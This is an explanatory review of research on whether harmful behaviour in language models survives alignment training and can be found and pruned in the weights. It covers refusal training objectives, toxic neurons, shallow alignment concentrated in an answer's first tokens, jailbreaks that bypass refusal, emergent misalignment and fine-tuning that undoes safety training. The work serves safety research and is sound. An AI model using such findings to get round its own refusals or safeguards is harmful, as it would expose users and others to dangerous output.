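# Unsafe subnetworks in aligned language models: whether harmful behaviour survives alignment training and can be located in the weights

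## Training stages, refusal and the idea of an unsafe subnetwork

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers in its matrices, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, so some of it is abusive or dangerous. Further training adjusts the same weights so that the model answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. A model with this safety training is called aligned.

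Aligned models still sometimes give harmful answers, and they do so more often under a jailbreak, meaning any manipulation that gets round the refusal. It is therefore unclear whether alignment training removes the harmful behaviour or only suppresses it. Researchers can test this by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, suppose that aligned models retain "unsafe tickets", sparse sets of weights left over from pre-training that trigger harmful outputs. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, find a small set of weights that harmful answers depend on, but they say alignment training made it so distinct. Both groups are looking for an unsafe subnetwork, a neutral term for a set of weights whose removal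 reduces harmful answers much more than it reduces other abilities.

### How a chat model is made

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model family of the same name. The institute pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected text (mathematics, code, question answering) and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. For the 32-billion-weight version, these stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 GPUs. The later stages that turned it into an assistant took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. This difference in training time makes it plausible that pre-training leaves deep traces, but doesn't prove it, because a short run can change behaviour a great deal.

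The pre-training loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token from a scam email therefore counts as much as one from an encyclopaedia. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Even so, developers do not necessarily want to remove everything undesirable from a model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. They want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

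Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with the answers wanted, and for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for the probabilities the model assigns. The loss penalises the model for each token of the answer that it gave a low probability, given the prompt and the answer so far. This is the same loss as in pre-training, but applied to different text and counted only on the assistant's side of the conversation. A refusal is one more demonstration, in which the prompt is a harmful request and the answer politely declines it. Because probabilities sum to one, making the refusal more likely makes other replies less likely, but the formula does not include the harmful reply.

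Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces demonstrations with judgements. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

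The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, so in their final version they added a third term, which rewards the model for still assigning high probability to pre-training text. This reversed much of the decline. Two of the three terms therefore favour keeping what the model already had.

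Mathematically the best possible solution to the two-term objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The optimum multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the SFT model was equally likely to refuse a request or to comply, and the reward for refusing is higher by five times β. Compliance then becomes about 148 times less likely than refusal, so the model complies less than one per cent of the time. Compliance is still possible, because any answer with a finite reward and some probability before training keeps some probability after it.

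Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. It works on pairs: a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l* to the same prompt. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gains *g_w* and *g_l* compare the model with its frozen earlier self: each is the rise in one answer's log-probability since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more, relative to the old model, than the rejected answer has. Unlike the SFT loss, this one does contain the harmful answer (as *y_l*), and its gradient lowers that answer's log-probability. But only the difference counts, so the loss can fall even while the rejected answer grows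 likelier, provided the preferred one gains more. The strength of the update also fades as the pair comes right. At a margin of zero its weighting factor is 0.5, and at a margin of 4 it is about 0.02. Training eases off once the harmful answer is sufficiently outranked, whether or not the model could still write it.

None of these objectives has a term that deletes anything. The closest is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks weights slightly at each training step, but it does not distinguish harmful weights from useful ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled re-run of the later training of a small OLMo 2 model, uses a weight decay of 0.1 in the stage before SFT, zero during SFT and DPO, and 0.01 in the final reinforcement learning. Si and colleagues are right that SFT and RLHF do not explicitly remove unsafe subnetworks. However, gradient descent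 changes weights in whatever way lowers the loss, and it could overwrite a harmful computation as a side effect. Only experiments on the trained weights can settle whether it does.

Some models have only been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to avoid harmful answers. The distinction matters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which appears often in this literature. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fine-tuned to follow instructions. Orgad and colleagues treat it as lacking explicit alignment training, but Si and colleagues list Mistral among aligned models. If Orgad and colleagues are right, a harmful answer from Mistral is little evidence of what alignment training fails to remove.

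### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. The model holds one vector for each token of the text, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at layer *l* as

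$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where *h* is the residual stream for one token, *a* the contribution of the attention sublayer and *f* that of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. After the last layer the model converts *h* into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The model joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection. The product goes directly back into the residual stream, so everything attention contributes passes through the output projection (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026).

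The MLP works on one token at a time and consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrite its output as a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each *v_i* is a value vector, a fixed strip of the second matrix. Each *m_i* is its activation, a number that depends on how well the current input *x* matches a corresponding strip *k_i* of the first matrix. Adding *m_i v_i* to the stream raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 14,336 value vectors in each, going by the dimensions in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). That makes 458,752 value vectors of 4,096 weights each, or about 1.9 billion of the model's 7 billion weights. The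 output projections hold roughly another half billion.

Single value vectors are meaningful to some extent. Geva and colleagues sampled value vectors and showed graduate students the 30 tokens that each one promotes most. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the students matched 37% of these tokens to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. The difference is real, but most of the tokens remain unexplained. More persuasive evidence is that turning up just ten chosen value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

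This decomposition shows how removal differs from suppression. Suppose a value vector promotes abusive words. Training could remove this effect by changing the vector, or suppress it by leaving the vector unchanged and altering what reaches the MLP, so that the vector's activation stays near zero on ordinary prompts. A user would notice no difference, but in the second case an unusual input could still activate the vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-2 after DPO much like the second case, as a model whose toxic capabilities training had bypassed.

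### Lottery tickets and unsafe tickets

The word "ticket" comes from research on pruning. Engineers had long known that they could remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but networks that small were hard to train from scratch. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that they could train well with the right starting weights. Its hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights θ₀ contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training iterations. The subnetwork's starting weights are written *m* ⊙ θ₀, where *m* is a mask of zeros and very few ones that marks which weights to keep.

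To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training and trained again, usually over several rounds. On small image-recognition networks, the winning tickets were 10–20% of the original size or less. As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, and the advantage disappeared. In one network pruned to 21% of its weights, the winning ticket reached its best validation loss 2.5 times sooner than the re-randomised version.

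Si and colleagues borrow the vocabulary but change nearly all of the method. They start from a finished model, never reset its weights to their starting values, and do not train the suspected subnetwork on its own. They also remove the unsafe ticket, whereas earlier researchers kept the winning ticket, and what remains is supposed to be a "safety ticket" that works as before. The earlier experiments on image classifiers therefore give the safety claim little direct support. They are encouraging because they show that small subnetworks can matter a lot, but whether harmful behaviour in a language model has such a subnetwork must be tested separately.

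Frankle and Carbin also make a different kind of claim, that the ticket is sufficient to do the whole job once trained. Pruning a finished model tests whether weights are necessary, by removing them and seeing whether the behaviour drops. Orgad and colleagues say explicitly that their evidence is of this second kind. If they keep only the weights they identified and set all others to zero, the model collapses, as expected, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to stay on topic. A test of necessity still needs a control, since damage anywhere might lower the quality of harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues pruned a random set of weights of matching magnitude, and also the weights ranked just below their chosen ones, and neither reproduced the effect.

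### Survival, localisation and origin

The phrase "unsafe tickets inherited from pre-training" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, survival, is that the model can still produce the harmful behaviour after alignment training. Researchers check this with a stress test, in which they bypass or switch off refusal and observe the model's output. The second, localisation, is that the behaviour depends on a small set of weights that other abilities don't need, which researchers can test by pruning. The third, origin, is that the behaviour came from pre-training. Testing this requires comparing models at different training stages or models trained on different data.

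Something a model learns can survive alignment without being locatable in a distinct part of the weights, as factual knowledge shows. It comes largely from pre-training and survives alignment, since aligned models still answer factual questions. Yet when Orgad and colleagues applied their pruning method to it as a control, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. Harmful behaviour might have been similar, inherited from pre-training but spread throughout the model.

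Finding a compact set of weights behind a behaviour also does not show that pre-training put the behaviour there. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. Orgad and colleagues found a sparse set of weights behind this effect. When they pruned those weights before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow task but misbehaved less on unrelated requests. Although the weights existed beforehand, the misbehaviour that depended on them appeared only when fine-tuning triggered it.

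Negative results also need careful interpretation. If pruning finds no unsafe subnetwork, the harmful behaviour may still survive, spread across many weights. A stress test that elicits no harmful behaviour may have been too weak.

### How researchers measure harm and usefulness

Si and colleagues report an unsafe rate, which is the share of a model's answers that Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 4, flags as unsafe and that contain no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. Both parts of this definition introduce error. On Meta's own test set, the classifier catches 69% of unsafe text and wrongly flags 11% of safe text, although it agreed with a second AI judge on 84% of answers in Si and colleagues' data. The refusal list includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful answer that carries a warning can count as safe. These errors matter less when comparing a model before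 and after pruning than when reading the rate as an absolute figure, unless pruning makes warnings more common.

The StrongREJECT score, which Orgad and colleagues use, grades answers more finely. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, define it as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model judge marks *refused* as 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, which are rescaled to 0 to 1 for the formula. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies in tone but contains nothing useful. Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders with the median verdict of five human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while their own rubric was off by 0.01.

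This is a large advantage for pruning experiments, because a damaged model may stop refusing and produce gibberish, which a phrase search would count as a successful jailbreak. However, a low score does not show whether the model was unwilling or unable to help. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so a low score under attack may partly reflect the attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the choice of grader, even among good ones, can change a study's conclusions. StrongREJECT held up well on both of the paper's datasets, but graders in general did worse on the one that left out refusals and kept ambiguous answers. Stress tests with refusal switched off tend to produce such ambiguous answers.

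A model that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal and usefulness. The over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless requests, worded to look suspicious, that the model declines. To measure usefulness, Si and colleagues have another language model rate answers to ordinary prompts from 1 to 10 and call the average the utility score. Orgad and colleagues instead use accuracy on standard tests, such as those of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The two measures of utility are not interchangeable, because a pruned model could keep its test accuracy but write stilted, overcautious replies, or write pleasantly but get more facts wrong.

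## What fine-tuning and preference training change inside the model

Researchers have examined models' output probabilities, activations and weights for signs that alignment training removes harmful behaviour, and most of what they found looks like suppression instead. They disagree about how the suppression is spread through the network, and much of the most relevant evidence comes from studies of abusive language and toy tasks rather than dangerous requests.

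### The optimum under a KL penalty

The formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the KL penalty is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the model in training, so the whole objective is one average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \,\right]$$

Let π\* stand for the solution already given, π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) divided by the rescaling constant *Z*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel:

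$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

*Z* does not depend on the model in training, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs in which the old model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. Rafailov and colleagues use the same rearrangement to derive DPO. They assume that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference in reward, where log *Z* cancels, so DPO has the same ideal solution.

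Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a request, a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.8. The harmful answer's reward is 5 lower than the refusal's, and its odds start at 1 to 4. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies these odds by e^−5, or about 0.0067, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer to about 0.17%. At β = 2, the factor is e^−2.5, or about 0.082, and the probability falls only to about 2.0%. Even at 0.17%, a user who sampled a thousand replies would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

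A language model assigns some probability to every string of tokens, even before any training, so a harmful answer's non-zero probability is not very informative by itself. The ratios between the probabilities of harmful answers are more informative. If two harmful answers get the same low reward, the optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so a competent harmful answer that was a thousand times likelier than a garbled one stays a thousand times likelier. At the exact optimum, the model can therefore still give the harmful answers it gave before, but it rarely does.

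This conclusion depends on the penalty and on a finite reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers could instead define a target that gives every forbidden answer a probability of exactly zero. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, and some recent training recipes leave the penalty out. In DPO, if annotators always prefer the refusal, the reward gap that best fits their choices is infinite, so the harmful answer keeps some probability only because training stops early.

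The derivation also describes only the model's outputs, so it does not show what happens to the weights. Many settings of the weights give almost the same probabilities, and the objective does little to preserve the harmful ability, because each answer counts in proportion to how often the model now gives it. Suppose training scrambled the harmful answers so badly that the distribution among them had a KL divergence of 100 from the old one. If harmful answers made up 0.17% of outputs and β = 1, this would lower the objective by only about 0.17, compared with a reward gap of 5, so gradient descent could destroy the ability with almost no penalty.

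### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and 355 million weights, before and after DPO. To locate toxicity, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the residual stream, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a vector in the same space as the value vectors in the model's MLPs, so they could select the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction. Several of these promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer while the model generated text cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the direction affects the output and isn't merely correlated with it.

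The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair normally and the rejected one while steered towards toxicity with the probe. Training lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, and its fit to ordinary Wikipedia text got only slightly worse.

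Lee and colleagues report that training hardly changed the weights. The cosine similarity between each parameter before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The toxic value vectors were also effectively unchanged, but they received lower activations on the same prompts. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the residual stream, so that it no longer matched the inputs that activate the toxic vectors.

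The cosine figure alone would be weak evidence, since a vector can shift by 14% of its length in a perpendicular direction and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. Lee and colleagues got stronger evidence by making a handful of the toxic vectors easier to activate, after which the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. The behaviour had survived DPO, because the model cannot have relearned it without further training.

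### A more distributed explanation

The account of how DPO suppressed the toxicity has held up less well. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They used activation patching on each model as it was before DPO, setting the activations of chosen neurons (here, a neuron is a value vector together with its activation) to those neurons' average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching only those neurons should have reproduced most of its effect.

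Toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect across the four models, and the share was highest in GPT-2, the model behind the original claim. In Mistral-7B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191, a fall of 0.316. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.455, a fall of 0.052, or about 16% of DPO's effect. An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would make the share 18%.

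| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP layers. They sort neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the activation is positive or negative. The activation functions in these models let through small negative values, so a neuron that is nominally off still contributes a little. DPO tends to lower the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raise those of neurons that point away from it. Patching all four groups together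 reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma.

It is not very surprising that the four groups succeeded, because Yang and colleagues filled them with exactly those neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen after DPO. In Mistral, these are 238,236 neurons, just over half of those in its MLPs. The other neurons' contribution had risen, and patching them raised toxicity to 0.611. The four groups are therefore more a way of classifying neurons than a set of components with distinct functions.

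A second experiment avoids this circularity. Yang and colleagues used only the probe and the activations from before DPO, and changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Mistral's toxicity score fell to 0.125, lower than DPO achieved, but its text matched real Wikipedia continuations less well. Very small changes are evidently enough to reduce toxicity if there are many of them and they all push toward that result.

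This result concerns where DPO acts and does not establish where the toxicity comes from. Training could suppress a behaviour by slightly adjusting hundreds of thousands of neurons even if the behaviour depended on only a few. Yang and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with an unsafe subnetwork, although they do not directly support one. The findings make it less likely that a researcher could locate such a subnetwork just by looking for the neurons that DPO changed most.

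Both studies use "toxicity" to mean mostly abusive language. The researchers gave the models unfinished passages to continue and scored the text with automatic classifiers of toxic comments (Perspective API in the first study, Detoxify in the second). Calm, accurate instructions for something dangerous would probably score low on either classifier. The researchers also didn't train these models to refuse requests, so the experiments provide little evidence about compliance with harmful ones. Even abusive language may be too varied for a single direction to represent. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards some of them and away from others.

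### Wrappers in small models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about whether abilities survive fine-tuning, but a different one about location. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability in place and adds a "wrapper", a small and often very local transformation on top of it. They used tiny models and artificial tasks so that they could know exactly which abilities a model had learned.

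The main experiment used a small transformer pre-trained on strings of letters, with counting how often a given letter occurred as one of its tasks. The pre-training data had many examples of counting the letter *a* and very few of counting *b*. The model was then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, in which case the old ability would be intact and "add one" would be the wrapper.

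The evidence fits this description. After fine-tuning, the model could no longer count *a*'s when asked, but pruning just 5 to 15 neurons revived the ability and reduced performance on the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*'s from the model's intermediate layers. Pruning here removed the suppression and left the ability in place, whereas researchers looking for unsafe subnetworks want to remove the harmful ability itself.

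Jain and colleagues tested the idea on more natural text, using small models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then briefly trained them to write twists again. In one version, 12% of stories still contained a twist after the fine-tuning, and 30 steps of further training raised this to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pre-training also started at 12% but reached only 31% after the same 30 steps. Because both models started at the same rate, the gap indicates that the first had retained something the control had to learn.

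It is uncertain how far this carries over to safety training. The researchers deliberately built the shortcut into the counting task, which may be why the wrapper was so compact. The effect also depended partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was clearest when the rate was a hundred times lower than in pre-training. When the rate was only ten times lower, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation as well. Real fine-tuning often uses low rates, so the first case may be more typical.

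Lee and colleagues noted that their result was different, with tiny changes spread over the layers and no compact wrapper. They suggested that the KL penalty was responsible, since it discourages large changes and ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Later measurements of how preference training changes weights make this explanation doubtful.

### How many weights training changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each training stage and counted the weights that had stayed the same. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly every layer and matrix except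 the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

They then repeated a DPO run from the same starting point but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model matched the first one in 94% of its weights and scored slightly higher on average across several reasoning tests. The paper presents this as going further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, since training only the small subnetwork reproduces almost the same model and not just the same accuracy. They also ran the same training twice with different random seeds. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

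The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the old one, made almost no difference to how many weights changed. In otherwise identical runs, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The training data mattered much more. DPO on text unlike what the model would write itself changed about 93% of the weights, whereas SFT on the model's own correct answers changed about 10%. This may also explain the tiny changes in GPT-2, because GPT-2 itself generated the preferred continuations in that experiment.

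These counts depend heavily on the number format used in training. Most large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models in bfloat16 and again in the more precise 32-bit format. Performance was identical, but the 32-bit updates were not sparse. Reinforcement learning had made small changes to all the weights, and rounding in bfloat16 had hidden most of them.

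Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% look the same in bfloat16 after the step. A change has to be larger than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to register in that format. A weight of 0.02 would need to move by about 0.00008, but a typical step moves it by only about 0.000003, or 1/26 as much. Standard training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so the small changes can accumulate until they show in bfloat16.

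Rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights using a threshold that scales with each weight's size. Reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as the rounding explanation predicts. But when they ran reinforcement learning five times from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the weights that changed overlapped more than chance would predict. They conclude that the pre-trained model's structure influences which weights visibly change, and that the sparsity is a surface artifact of this influence.

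The papers also disagree about where the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly updates the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found updates spread evenly across layers. *Sparsity Curse* and the three replies on rounding deal mainly with training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers. Safety training may well behave the same way, since Mukherjee and colleagues also saw sparse updates with ordinary preference data, but none of these papers tested refusals specifically.

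Even if preference training leaves most weights unchanged, harmful behaviour does not necessarily survive it. Most aligned models first go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes nearly all the pre-trained weights. The amount of change in the weights is also a poor measure of what a model has lost. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in an image classifier small enough to train to convergence many times. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96%.

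The same study gives a better reason to expect harmful abilities to survive alignment training. When the researchers taught a 3-billion-weight Qwen model new skills in mathematics, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning preserved its other abilities much better than SFT did at the same level of new skill. They attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, which keeps it close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. However, nobody was trying to suppress the abilities in these tests. Harmful abilities might not be preserved as well, because safety training targets them directly.

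### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only how it begins. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the first token a hundred times less likely makes the whole answer a hundred times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares base and aligned versions of Gemma and Llama 2, open models from Google and Meta, and concludes that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

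The KL-penalised optimum leads to the same pattern under a simple assumption. Suppose that every answer with a complying opening earns the same low reward, whatever comes next. The factor e^(*r*/β) is then identical for all of them and cancels when one asks how the model continues after that opening:

$$\pi^*(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

In the earlier example, the entire fall from 20% to 0.17% would happen in the opening words. If someone got the model past those words, it would behave as it did before this training. If the reward also favoured answers that start to comply and then break off, the later tokens would change too. Shallow alignment may therefore be partly due to the training examples, in which a refusal normally comes at the start.

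In a related paper, *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training teaches a model that can already fulfil harmful requests to choose between fulfilling and refusing them, and gives it a few stock refusals. In aligned and unaligned versions of three Llama models, they compared the internal state for a harmful request alone with the states when the opening words of a refusal or a compliant reply were added. The state for the request alone was closer to the refusal state in the aligned versions and to the compliant state in the unaligned ones. This pattern appeared in both early and late layers. They accept that this is not proof, because safety training may also make subtler changes that such distances don't capture.

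Later work qualifies the idea that alignment is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal recognition of harm persists well into a harmful answer, long after the point where the model would usually have refused, and even grows clearer. This signal is hard to read from the answer's own tokens, but it shows up when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer and examine the model's internal state there. The shallow part seems to be the link between recognising harm and acting on that recognition.

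Different training can also extend that link further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with training arranged in stages. Standard DPO therefore has some effect beyond the first few words. Over the whole answer, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO, and the resulting model held up better against attacks that bypass the opening. But suppression measures how unlikely certain unsafe answers have become, and a model could reach either average with the weights behind those answers still in place.

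## Whether the harmful behaviour comes from pre-training

A harmful answer from a finished model does not show when the model learned to give it. The model may have learned it in pre-training, or in fine-tuning through harmful examples or emergent misalignment. To find out which, researchers can change the pre-training data, repeat the later training exactly, and check whether the finished model behaves differently. They can also track the behaviour across checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), as Orgad and colleagues do with OLMo models.

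Changing the pre-training data is the stronger test because it can show cause and effect, but it requires pre-training a model from scratch at least twice. The experiments so far use small models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. If the finished models differ, the data may be the source of the harmful behaviour, or it may only affect how well later training suppresses a behaviour that the model would have had anyway. Comparing the models before alignment training as well as after it helps to distinguish these two explanations.

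### Elasticity

An approach that takes less compute is to train an aligned model further and see which behaviours return. Later training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to a property they call elasticity. An aligned model is elastic if a simple procedure, using a much smaller dataset than the one used to align it, can bring it back to within a small fixed distance of its state before alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues measure this distance by how well the model compresses data.

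Compression is relevant because a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, which is one bit if *p* is 0.5 and about 6.6 bits if *p* is 0.01. The total number of bits for a text is the training loss in different units.

Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree, in which every path from the root is a possible response and every branch has a probability. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers. If it learns from several datasets, they assume that it learns the tree for the pooled data, where each probability is an average weighted by the size of the datasets:

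$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

The largest dataset therefore dominates. Let *D*₁ be the pre-training data, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment data, and *D*₃ an even smaller dataset that someone adds later. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for how badly the model compresses the first two. The main theorem is that as *D*₃ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

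where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, new training damages the model's fit to the alignment data something like 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker one stretches further.

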